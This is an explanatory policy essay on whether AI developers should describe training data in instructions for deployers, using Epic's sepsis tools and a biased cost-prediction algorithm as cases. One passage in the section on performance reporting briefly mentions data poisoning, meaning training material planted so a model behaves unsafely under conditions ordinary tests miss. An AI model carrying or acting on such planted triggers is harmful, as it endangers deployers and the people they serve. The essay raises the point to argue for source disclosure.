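# Should training data disclosure be a product-safety obligation?

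## What training data disclosure is and who receives it

Training data is the set of examples an AI system learns from. A learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Training data disclosure states where the examples came from, what dates, people and languages they cover, how they were labelled, what the developer removed or filled in, and how many there were. Developers know these facts or could find them out, but the hospitals, banks and employers that use the systems mostly don't know them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to demand some disclosure, though often to someone other than the organisation that uses the product.

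The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines training data more narrowly than everyday speech does, as only the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish it from validation data, which a developer uses to tune the learning process, and testing data, which the developer uses to check the system before sale. Accuracy figures come from testing data, so a developer can publish a full account of how well a system works, for whom and under what conditions (performance disclosure), without revealing anything about what the system learned from.

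### A hospital example

One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

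A tool like this learns from past patients, each labelled with whether they had sepsis and, if so, when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who evaluated the tool there, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained on those labels learns to predict which cases clinicians recognised and when. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the tool also used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have made the problem worse because a doctor's own suspicion could raise the score.

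Epic's information sheet put the tool's accuracy at 76% to 83%, measured as "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 50%. Singh and colleagues tested the tool on close to 40,000 hospitalisations and got 63%. They used a definition of sepsis nearer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores from patients whom the tool had flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh criticised Epic's definition of sepsis as meaning little to a hospital or its patients, but did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. An accurate description of the sepsis labels gives a careful reader reason to doubt the reported accuracy before anyone tests the tool.

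Labels are one of several items a disclosure can cover. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the data used to train the copy at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Epic first built the model on data from three other health systems. The hospital group then trained it locally on about 250,000 visits by adult patients between January and May 2023. This description gives the data's source, size and dates, and some information about the patients. The label was now Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

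The description should also cover how missing entries are handled. When a record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the software assumed the patient was breathing room air, so a patient on oxygen whose nurse had not charted it would presumably look healthier than they were.

Some of these facts matter more than others. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the tool's performance on visits from March to August 2024, even though the five months of data came from winter and spring and infections vary with the season. The choice of label mattered more. With the same tool and patients, the area under the curve was 89% against Sepsis-3, 94% against the definition used for federal quality reporting and 85% against the one used for public health surveillance.

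It also matters which patients are in the training data, because hospitals treat different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A cancer centre would therefore want to know how many patients like its own were in the training data. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the cases a system handles in use.

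Two more items, the languages covered and the use of synthetic data, matter chiefly for systems that handle text. Synthetic data is generated by a computer program rather than collected from the world. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the use of synthetic data with descriptions of a dataset's content and construction. It lists supply-chain facts, such as vendors, licences, consent and labellers' pay, under a separate heading, and treats access to the data itself as another level of transparency. A duty to describe the sepsis data would not require anyone to share patient records.

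### Developers, deployers and affected people

Epic is the developer here, the organisation that builds and supplies a system, which the EU AI Act calls the "provider". The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The patient is the affected person, who didn't choose the tool and will probably never see its manual. A disclosure can protect the patient only through something the hospital does.

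Real supply chains are more complicated. At Mass General Brigham, the developer fixed the model's architecture and inputs, while the hospital group supplied the local records and trained the model on them, so the deployer knew the most recent training data better than the developer did. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model that other firms build into their products, adds another firm to the chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes such a chain for a hiring tool.

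In the 2026 paper's account, the model's developer publishes a summary for everyone and gives further information to a firm that builds hiring software. That firm delivers the software with instructions to an employer's HR department, which must be able to explain its decisions to applicants. Information about the data can be lost at each handover.

### Four recipients

A developer can owe a description of training data to four recipients. An authority receives technical documentation, which shows how the product meets the law. Deployers do not normally see this file. They receive instructions for use, which give them the information they need to use the product for its proper purpose. The public receives a general summary, which California's AB 2013 requires from generative AI developers and the EU AI Act requires for general-purpose models. A court may receive evidence after someone suffers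 harm.

The four recipients use the same facts for different purposes. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, expect the files that regulators require to lack the practical detail a deployer needs. They also distinguish documentation from transparency, since a company can keep thorough records without showing them to outsiders. A court can compel a much fuller account than any manual would contain, but too late to protect the person already injured. Only the deployer makes the day-to-day decisions about whether to use the system and how far to trust it, so the safety argument for disclosure depends mainly on disclosure to the deployer.

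### Safety law and liability law

Product safety law sets duties that a manufacturer must meet before it sells a product. Under rules for medical devices, for example, the manufacturer must first design out the hazard if possible, then add protection such as alarms, and then use information and training to address the risks that remain. Product liability law determines who pays after an injury.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is a liability law that entitles people injured by defective products, including software, to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. When deciding whether a product is defective, judges must consider its instructions, its composition and the safety requirements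 that apply to it. They presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A disclosure duty in safety law could therefore affect later lawsuits, even if no regulator enforced it.

### Warnings, instructions and ingredients

American product liability law recognises a claim for failure to warn, which applies when a product is defective because its warnings or instructions were inadequate. According to the Restatement (Third), an influential summary of US law quoted in *How to Create Good Product Instructions* (Ross, 2021), instructions "inform persons how to use and consume products safely", while warnings alert people to the existence and nature of a risk so that they can act carefully or decline to use the product.

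On its own, a description of training data resembles a list of ingredients more than a warning or an instruction. For the first sepsis tool, the ingredient would be "onset set at the time of clinical intervention". A warning would read "alerts may come after staff have already begun treatment". An instruction might be "choose the alert threshold on your own patients", since Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another.

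Ingredient lists protect some people, such as shoppers with a nut allergy, who can check the label and avoid products containing nuts. This works because the shoppers know about their allergy and the link between nuts and harm is settled. To use training data disclosure in the same way, a hospital would need comparable knowledge of its own patients and of how a gap in the data leads to a wrong score. If the developer already knows of a specific danger, a plain warning means the hospital doesn't have to work it out from the data. The harder cases are dangers the developer has not foreseen, perhaps because they arise only from one deployer's particular circumstances.

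### Datasheets and model cards

The idea of a standard document for training data came from computer scientists. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed it from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper also cited clinical trials with too narrow a range of participants, which had produced drugs that were more dangerous for some groups. Its template's questions cover a dataset's purpose and contents, how and when its creators collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which groups of people appear in it. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

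Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who create datasets and people who choose a dataset for their own work. A hospital that buys a finished sepsis tool is in neither group.

The model card came closer to the hospital's position. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model, with its intended uses and its test results broken down by group. The expected readers included organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and individuals affected by its output. The paper gave training data its own section but cautioned that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and suggested basic facts about the distribution of the data as a minimum. The format therefore centred on performance and made full detail on training data optional. Making that detail compulsory in instructions would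 go further than the paper did.

Both formats became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes the use of model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It also cites studies that found such documents inconsistent and often incomplete. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registries.

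### Five steps from a disclosure to less harm

A disclosure in the instructions can protect a patient only if the developer writes it accurately, it reaches the deployer, someone there reads and understands it, and the deployer does something differently as a result.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a disclosure is accurate. Shen and colleagues explain that a trained model reveals little about its data, so a false statement may surface only if an insider or a supplier complains. Gebru and colleagues never offered the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. The items a law lists may also not be the ones its purpose requires, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. For example, a sepsis disclosure could give the exact number of patients but omit the billing codes.

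Dutta and colleagues report that full details of how Epic's second version was developed are available to customers, so getting the information to them may be easy in that case. But the details may not reach the person who sets the alert threshold, and that person is even less certain to read them. Ross, who has advised manufacturers for decades, thinks consumers skip instructions because they find them boring, confusing, too long or incomplete. The comparison is limited, because hospitals employ specialists and have more at stake than a consumer with a household appliance.

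A reader can know every word in a disclosure and still not understand what it implies. If "antibiotic orders" appears in a list of inputs, the reader has to work out that the alarm may repeat what the doctor already suspects. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study whose researchers suspected something similar about the Epic tool, but they were specialists studying the problem.

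A hospital could then act on the disclosure by declining the tool, keeping it off certain wards, resetting the threshold or testing it on its own records first. Wong and colleagues recommend local testing to every hospital that adopts the second version, and observe that health systems commonly install such tools without it. The disclosure adds little if a hospital would have run the test anyway, but may add a great deal if it prompts the test.

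The chance of success falls with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds four times in five when the one before it has succeeded. The whole sequence then succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a single competent reader who publishes a finding can alert hundreds of hospitals. Disclosure might also work without any readers. Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering the questions would make dataset creators reflect and change course while they still could. But that benefit depends on the developer having to write the document, so a confidential file for an authority might secure it just as well.

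### The question

Should the law require a developer to describe training data in the instructions for use, on the ground that the deployer needs this information to use the product safely?

Copyright and privacy concerns drive much of the demand for public summaries of training data, but they are separate from the safety question, because they could justify a duty to disclose that does nothing for safety. Existing laws differ. The EU AI Act calls for the instructions of high-risk systems to include information about training data "when appropriate", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 13* page. A US rule required certified health software to offer such details about predictive tools from January 2025. A disclosure duty also has to be more worthwhile than the alternatives, especially a requirement to tell the deployer how well the system performs on people like those it will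 serve.

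## The case for putting training data in the instructions

Support for the duty comes from computer scientists who study documentation and from public officials worried about discrimination. The computer scientists start from the reasoning behind datasheets, which is that anyone who builds with a component should know its limits. The officials often start from a harm, as when US Senator Wyden (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee of "AI tools being developed with data that perpetuate racial biases". In a letter opposing the repeal of a federal disclosure rule, the California Department of Justice (2026) compared a description of a tool and its data to a nutrition label.

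The case rests more on reasoning and examples than on measured results. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. Only eight of the formats came with any empirical evidence.

### What only the developer knows

The developer chose the records, dropped some, filled gaps in others and picked the label. Winecoff and Bogen point out that nobody can deduce these choices from a system's components, and that the choices may be very hard to reconstruct later unless the developer records them at the time. For missing values, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that a datasheet record how the developer filled them and what the filled cells now mean, so that the next user doesn't have to reverse-engineer this information.

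Experts run into this limit even when vendors cooperate. Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, compared more than 40 models that predict patients' medical costs. The vendors lent their software for free and helped install it, but Hileman and Steele still could not see every variable in some of the models. They chose their method for adjusting the models to a new population partly because it "required the least amount of transparency into the inner workings".

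Hospitals have less access than that. In August 2022, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals how they handle racial and ethnic disparities in the commercial decision tools they use. According to the California Department of Justice, many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the vendor had modelled the data, and said important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether this reduced bias. The department gives no count of hospitals, so its findings don't measure how common these problems are.

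### Judging the fit: an invented example

A deployer also needs a description of the data to spot distribution shift between the developer's patients and its own. The template by Gebru and colleagues therefore includes questions about whether a dataset is representative of a larger population and what proportion of it falls into each group, such as an age band.

The following example is invented. A tool looks for a disease and catches 90% of cases in patients under 65 but only 70% in patients aged 65 and over. The share of true cases that a tool catches is its sensitivity. The developer and the hospital have different mixes of patients:

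| Group | Sensitivity | Share of developer's cases | Share of hospital's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 65 and over | 70% | 10% | 70% |

Overall sensitivity is the average of the group sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of cases. If *s* is the sensitivity in a group and *w* is that group's share of all cases, then:

overall sensitivity = (*w*₁ × *s*₁) + (*w*₂ × *s*₂)

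For the developer, this gives (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.88, and the developer truthfully reports 88%. For the hospital, it gives (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.76. Missed cases double from 12 to 24 in every 100, even though the tool works as well in each age group as it did for the developer.

If the instructions had stated that only 10% of the developer's cases were older patients, the hospital would have had a reason to distrust the 88%, but it could not have worked out the size of the loss. With that mix, a tool that catches 88% of cases overall might catch no older patients, in which case the hospital would catch about 29% of its cases, or it might catch every older patient, in which case the hospital would catch 96%. To calculate its own rate, the hospital needs results by age group. It can then put its own shares of older and younger patients into the formula and get 76% without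 knowing the developer's mix.

The example also makes simplifying assumptions that favour both the developer and the hospital. The 88% depends on the mix of patients in the testing data, and the example assumes that the training data has the same mix. The tool might do worse on older patients because the training data has too few of them, but the disease might also be harder to detect in old age. The formula needs each group's share of cases, but dataset descriptions more often give each group's share of patients. The hospital's older patients may also be sicker than the developer's, in which case the 70% wouldn't apply to them. Finding out how often a mismatch in the training data predicts a failure requires studies of deployed systems rather than arithmetic.

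### A label that hid a hazard

If the concern is whether a model fits the population it is used on, disclosing its performance seems better than disclosing its training data. Advocates of performance disclosure have a harder time answering the argument from labels, because any flaw in the labels also affects the performance figure, as happened with the first sepsis tool.

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool, with unusual access to its inputs, scores and label. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored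 above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Without using race, the tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated a high score as a sign of high need. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs each year than equally ill White patients, so a tool that predicted costs accurately would underrate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons for the lower costs, including transport, competing demands from work, discrimination and distrust of the health system. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.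 This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A breakdown of performance by race would not have revealed this if the developer had measured performance against its own label, which was cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. All three models performed reasonably well on all three outcomes, so ordinary accuracy figures were little help in choosing between them. The developer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients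 and confirmed the bias. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

Banks and employers face similar problems with labels. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring tools may predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices, and that credit scores predict outcomes tied to income and so incorporate disparities in pay.

### Would a description of the label have exposed it?

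The label was public. Obermeyer and colleagues do not name the developer, but Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies it as Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group. Three years before the study, Hileman and Steele's public report for the Society of Actuaries described Optum's product, Impact Pro, as predicting future expenditures. Obermeyer and colleagues say the report's comparison included the tool they studied, and Impact Pro was the only Optum product in it. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients with the same needs. Anyone who combined these two facts could have predicted the bias.

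Hileman and Steele had no reason to do so, because they were testing how well the models predicted cost. They listed accuracy checks by medical condition, age and sex, cost range, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. A check by race would probably have found little anyway, because the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

Optum's reply makes it even less likely that a line in the manual would have been enough. Morse quotes the company thanking the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost", while calling their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. Optum said it meant the cost model to be one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. But doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with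 the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Hospital staff, however, may never have seen the actuarial report, which is not a user manual. They may also have believed that the tool predicted complex health needs, which was its purpose according to Obermeyer and colleagues. Medical Economics reports that Obermeyer later advised the Senate Finance Committee that a developer whose algorithm predicts cost should not be able to say it predicts risk or need.

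The instructions could have read: "This score predicts next year's spending. It will understate the needs of patients who have had less access to care." The developer could have written the second sentence, a warning, only if it had already noticed the problem, and nothing in the study suggests that it had. The first sentence describes the label, so the developer could have written it at any time, but it helps only readers who think to ask whether spending is a fair stand-in for illness.

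More readers would ask that now. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and gives the cost label as its example. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, recommends writing down what an ideal algorithm would predict before looking at any data. A buyer who follows either document needs to know the label to start. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* traces the failure to possible gaps in what data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians understood, so the buyer needs training too.

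A description of the label would probably not have prompted a typical hospital to act in 2016. It would be more likely to prompt action today if the label had the same flaw, because that mistake is now famous. For a label problem that nobody has yet described, the likelihood is closer to what it was in 2016.

### Deployers too small to test

Supporters of disclosure respond to the advice to test locally by pointing out that many deployers have too few patients for a test to mean much, particularly in rare groups. If a small hospital sees 20 older patients with the disease in the invented example and the tool catches 14, the observed sensitivity is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). The hospital would need several years of cases to narrow that range, and would be using the tool on patients in the meantime.

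Some problems can be detected with fewer patients than this suggests. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the cost-label case and detected the biased label in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But a rural clinic may not have 500 patients from the group in question, and it could compare labels only if its records included alternatives, such as counts of chronic conditions.

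A developer with data from many hospitals is better placed to run such tests, which is a reason to make it publish results by group. But the developer may also have too few patients from very rare groups. If the instructions state that the training and testing data included 12 patients with a particular condition, a clinic that treats many such patients learns that nobody knows how well the tool works for them. An overall accuracy figure would give the clinic the impression that the tool was known to work for these patients.

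### Something to demand and enforce

A legal duty would also strengthen the buyer's position before and after the sale. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, expects procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees to use this kind of disclosure to compare vendors and audit the tools they have bought. He argues that it was never mainly for the doctor at the bedside. Without a common minimum, each buyer has to write its own questions for every tool. A large hospital group can perhaps insist on answers, but a small clinic has little bargaining power.

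Buyers also have legal duties. The California Department of Justice points out that federal civil rights rules require health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. A provider would struggle to do that if the vendor won't say what the inputs are. This supports listing a tool's inputs, but it does not by itself require the vendor to describe the records the tool was trained on.

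Once a seller has described its data in writing, a customer or an enforcer can hold the seller to that description. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces, a company that sells AI products to hospitals, over allegedly deceptive claims about accuracy. The terms, listed in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), require Pieces to document the type of data or models used in training, explain what its products are for and disclose their known limitations. According to HIPAA Journal, Pieces must give customers this documentation, and the agreement lasts five years.

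The settlement is a precedent for treating a description of training data as something customers need to use a product safely, along with descriptions of the product's limits and known misuses. But it binds only one company and requires little detail. Pieces could arguably comply by stating that it trained on "hospital records", but a hospital would not learn from that how many of the patients were over 65 or what the labels measured.

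## The case against, and what its holders would do instead

Supporters of the duty would want more detail than a phrase like "hospital records", but its critics doubt that even a full description of training data belongs in the instructions. Some would give the deployer test results instead. Others would show the data to regulators, rely on safer products and lawsuits, or publish a summary for reasons unrelated to safety. Several of these critics wrote about AI regulation in general or about consumer law, so applying their arguments to an AI system's manual is an inference.

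### Report performance instead

The most direct way to inform a hospital buying a sepsis tool is to report how often the tool catches sepsis and when it fails. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2023) argues that governments should regulate performance and leave the process to companies. Castro gives the example of credit scoring, where a regulator could order lenders to train their models on diverse datasets. Castro would instead have lenders verify that a model assesses risk accurately for every legally protected group, and let them decide how to achieve that. Performance measures would also let buyers compare products.

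Castro was objecting to rules about which data a company uses, but the same reasoning applies to rules about describing that data. If good data is only a means to accuracy, a buyer with reliable accuracy figures has less need to know about the data. Knowing about it may even mislead the buyer. A developer can give extra weight to an under-represented group during training, which is one reason Shen and colleagues say that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A hospital that rejected a tool because only 10% of its training cases were older patients might be turning down a good one.

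Doctors do want performance figures. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 72% of physicians rated performance and validation data as useful, and 78% said the same of information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored. AMIA, an association of health informatics professionals, cites the survey in a letter defending the US disclosure rule (AMIA 2026). None of the results AMIA quotes concerns training data, so they don't show whether physicians would choose information about training data or about performance if they could have only one.

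Supporters of the duty reply that a performance figure is useful only if the test measures the right outcome. The cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might have passed Castro's test, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But medical records often contain only a stand-in, such as cost, for the outcome that matters. Credit scoring is an easier case, because whether a borrower repays is close to what the lender wants to know.

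A model can also score well because its training data contained the test. Suppose a language model faces 1,000 questions and has seen 200 of them with their answers. If it gets all 200 right and 70% of the other 800, it scores 76%, but a deployer with new questions should expect 70%. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives this problem as one reason to want information about training data. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data that makes the model behave unsafely in certain circumstances, which an ordinary test may never create. A list of sources would help a buyer judge how exposed the model was to poisoning, though it wouldn't reveal the planted material.

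Some models also learn from other models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt. Developers rarely disclosed in a standard form which other models had shaped theirs, for example by generating training text or rating answers. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that puts "Heritage over Capability". Not knowing a model's heritage could matter to a bank that uses one model to check another's work. If both learned from the same third model, they may share its mistakes, and separate accuracy figures wouldn't show that.

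Independent testing would answer some of these objections. Castro points to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reviews the accuracy of facial recognition systems. An outside tester can use cases the developer has never seen and check results against a better measure of the outcome than the developer's labels. Where such tests exist, the case for also describing the training data is much weaker.

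### Let regulators and auditors check the data

A hospital that reads "250,000 adult visits" cannot verify the number. Shen and colleagues say that an auditor would need a large random sample of the data, or all of it, to judge how representative it is. A developer could give a regulator that access without publishing anything. Legal scholars call this approach qualified transparency, and *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) examines its use by oversight bodies under the EU AI Act.

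*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) describes methods that trace a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Governments could require developers to let qualified outside auditors use these methods. An auditor could then start from a suspicious answer and look for the data behind it, without going through the entire dataset. Auditors would need secure access under rules that protect trade secrets, but developers would not have to give the public access.

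Current law already provides for some disclosure. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what regulators, auditors, courts and the public can obtain under various laws. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it lists documentation as guaranteed, and the model and its training data as available on request or in some cases. For American rulings such as Loomis, a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in sentencing, it lists only documentation.

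The other argument for this approach is that it protects trade secrets. The AI company xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 in court, arguing that its choice and use of datasets are trade secrets. Hattingh mostly defends the law but finds it plausible that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest. Sending a description to hundreds of customers is closer to publishing it than filing it with one authority is.

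Leaving the matter to regulators is a problem because they don't know the deployer's circumstances. A regulator could confirm how many of the developer's cases were older patients, but only the hospital knows how many older patients it treats. Regulators may also struggle to check the data. Castro quotes the European Commission's assessment that authorities often lack the resources, expertise and technical tools to supervise AI risks effectively.

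Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the facts a hospital needs. Hattingh explains that a developer can disclose that it filtered its data without revealing how, and that general information is harder to claim as a trade secret than specific methods. Patients' ages, the dates of the records and the meaning of the labels are mostly general information. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026 and that the company is appealing. Giving regulators access solves the verification problem, but it doesn't justify withholding a short description from deployers.

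### Make the product safer

The broadest argument against the duty comes from two law professors who were not writing about AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, examined laws that require one party to give another standard information to help with a decision, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of surgery. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, and reviewed research on whether such disclosures work. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, stated their conclusion that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

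They argue that disclosure's success depends on too many people. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, sellers have to supply it properly, and readers have to understand and use it. Even people who mean to act often don't. Only about 15% of those who leave an investment seminar planning to change their investments do so. Disclosures also compete for attention. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, repeats their count of 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. In a sepsis tool's manual, a page about data sources could distract readers from the warning that alerts may come late.

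Disclosure can also protect the seller. American courts may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a formally correct disclosure defeats the customer's claim that the term was hidden, even if it told the customer nothing useful. A developer whose manual said "trained to predict cost" might tell a court that the hospital had been warned. Optum's reply to the bias study criticised the hospital's use of the model, which suggests how a developer could argue such a defence.

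Lawmakers may also stop looking for better remedies once they have passed a disclosure law. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge lawmakers to decide which problems need serious regulation and then work out what would help. They offer no single replacement for disclosure, but their earlier paper suggests expert advice, ratings and sensible default options, and accepts that governments will sometimes have to ban a practice.

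Product safety law is more definite. The medical device rules mentioned earlier put design first, safeguards second and information last, because a guard on a blade protects a tired worker who has never opened the manual, but a warning does not. Similarly, under the Restatement (Third), a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out a danger can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

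For the two hospital tools, the order might work as follows. The safeguards are invented.

| Step | Cost-prediction tool | First sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Predict a mix of health and cost | Train on a clinical definition of sepsis |
| Add a safeguard | Send patients with low scores but many chronic conditions to a doctor for review | Keep alerts off until the hospital has tested the tool on its own patients |
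| Inform the user | "Understates the needs of patients with less access to care" | "Alerts may come after staff have begun treatment" |

Changing a system's design can do far more than adding a sentence to its manual. Replacing the cost label removed most of the bias and required nothing of the hospital's staff. Deployers can also change how they use a prediction. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. The University of California San Francisco reported that poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. A clinic could instead use the same predictions to offer those patients reminders or transport, making them less likely to miss appointments.

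Liability gives developers a financial reason to make such changes. Castro notes that laws on product liability and discrimination already apply to AI, and argues that new rules are often unnecessary.

Supporters of the duty answer that hospitals aren't consumers. Bubb says the critique typically concerns relatively inexperienced people facing unfamiliar and complex decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves accept that people who make the same decision regularly become expert at it. AMIA says health systems request and review model cards before they adopt a tool. Its physician members say they would distrust a tool whose training they couldn't assess, even though they might not always look. But AMIA admits there isn't yet enough evidence to judge how well the US rule works.

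This answer is convincing for a large hospital group, but less so for a clinic that, like the first-time mortgage borrower, buys rarely and has no review committee. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure gives the most help to the people who need it least, which weakens the claim that a data description would protect deployers too small to run their own tests. The clinic would benefit mainly if a larger hospital read the description and shared its findings.

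Disclosure can also change the behavior of people who learn little from it. Bubb cites a study in which posting calorie counts cut the average calories per purchase at Starbucks by 6%, although customers' knowledge of the counts didn't measurably improve. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants influenced customers and made the restaurants cleaner. Training data has no obvious equivalent of a letter grade, but a developer that has to disclose that its data includes no patients over 80 might decide to add some.

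Bubb therefore recommends testing which disclosures work, without presuming against all of them. Similarly, the California Department of Justice thinks that if providers find model cards hard to use, the government should revise the requirement before it considers dropping it.

Putting design first, safeguards second and information last doesn't rule out the duty either. A developer can design out only the hazards it knows about, and some arise only from one hospital's mix of patients, so information still has a role, though as a last resort. The danger that disclosure will shield the seller is harder to dismiss, because a legal duty would make the description look more official. Lawmakers could address this by stating that a description of training data never counts as a warning of the dangers that follow from that data.

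### Publish a summary for other reasons

Authors, newspapers and people whose personal data ends up in a model will never receive its instructions for use. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that people can exercise their rights only if they know what was in the training data, where it came from and how developers processed it. According to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*, privacy watchdogs also need this information to assess whether a model may have learned from sensitive data. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* calls for minimum public standards that would let researchers and civil society examine the data. These arguments would hold even if disclosure never prevented an injury, so a lawmaker who accepts them need not call a public summary a safety measure.

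Developers object that disclosing training data would reveal trade secrets. COMMUNIA's *transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024) replies that the EU AI Act requires a list of ingredients, not the recipe. The Act's preamble says the training data summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. A developer can comply by listing its main datasets and describing its other sources in general terms.

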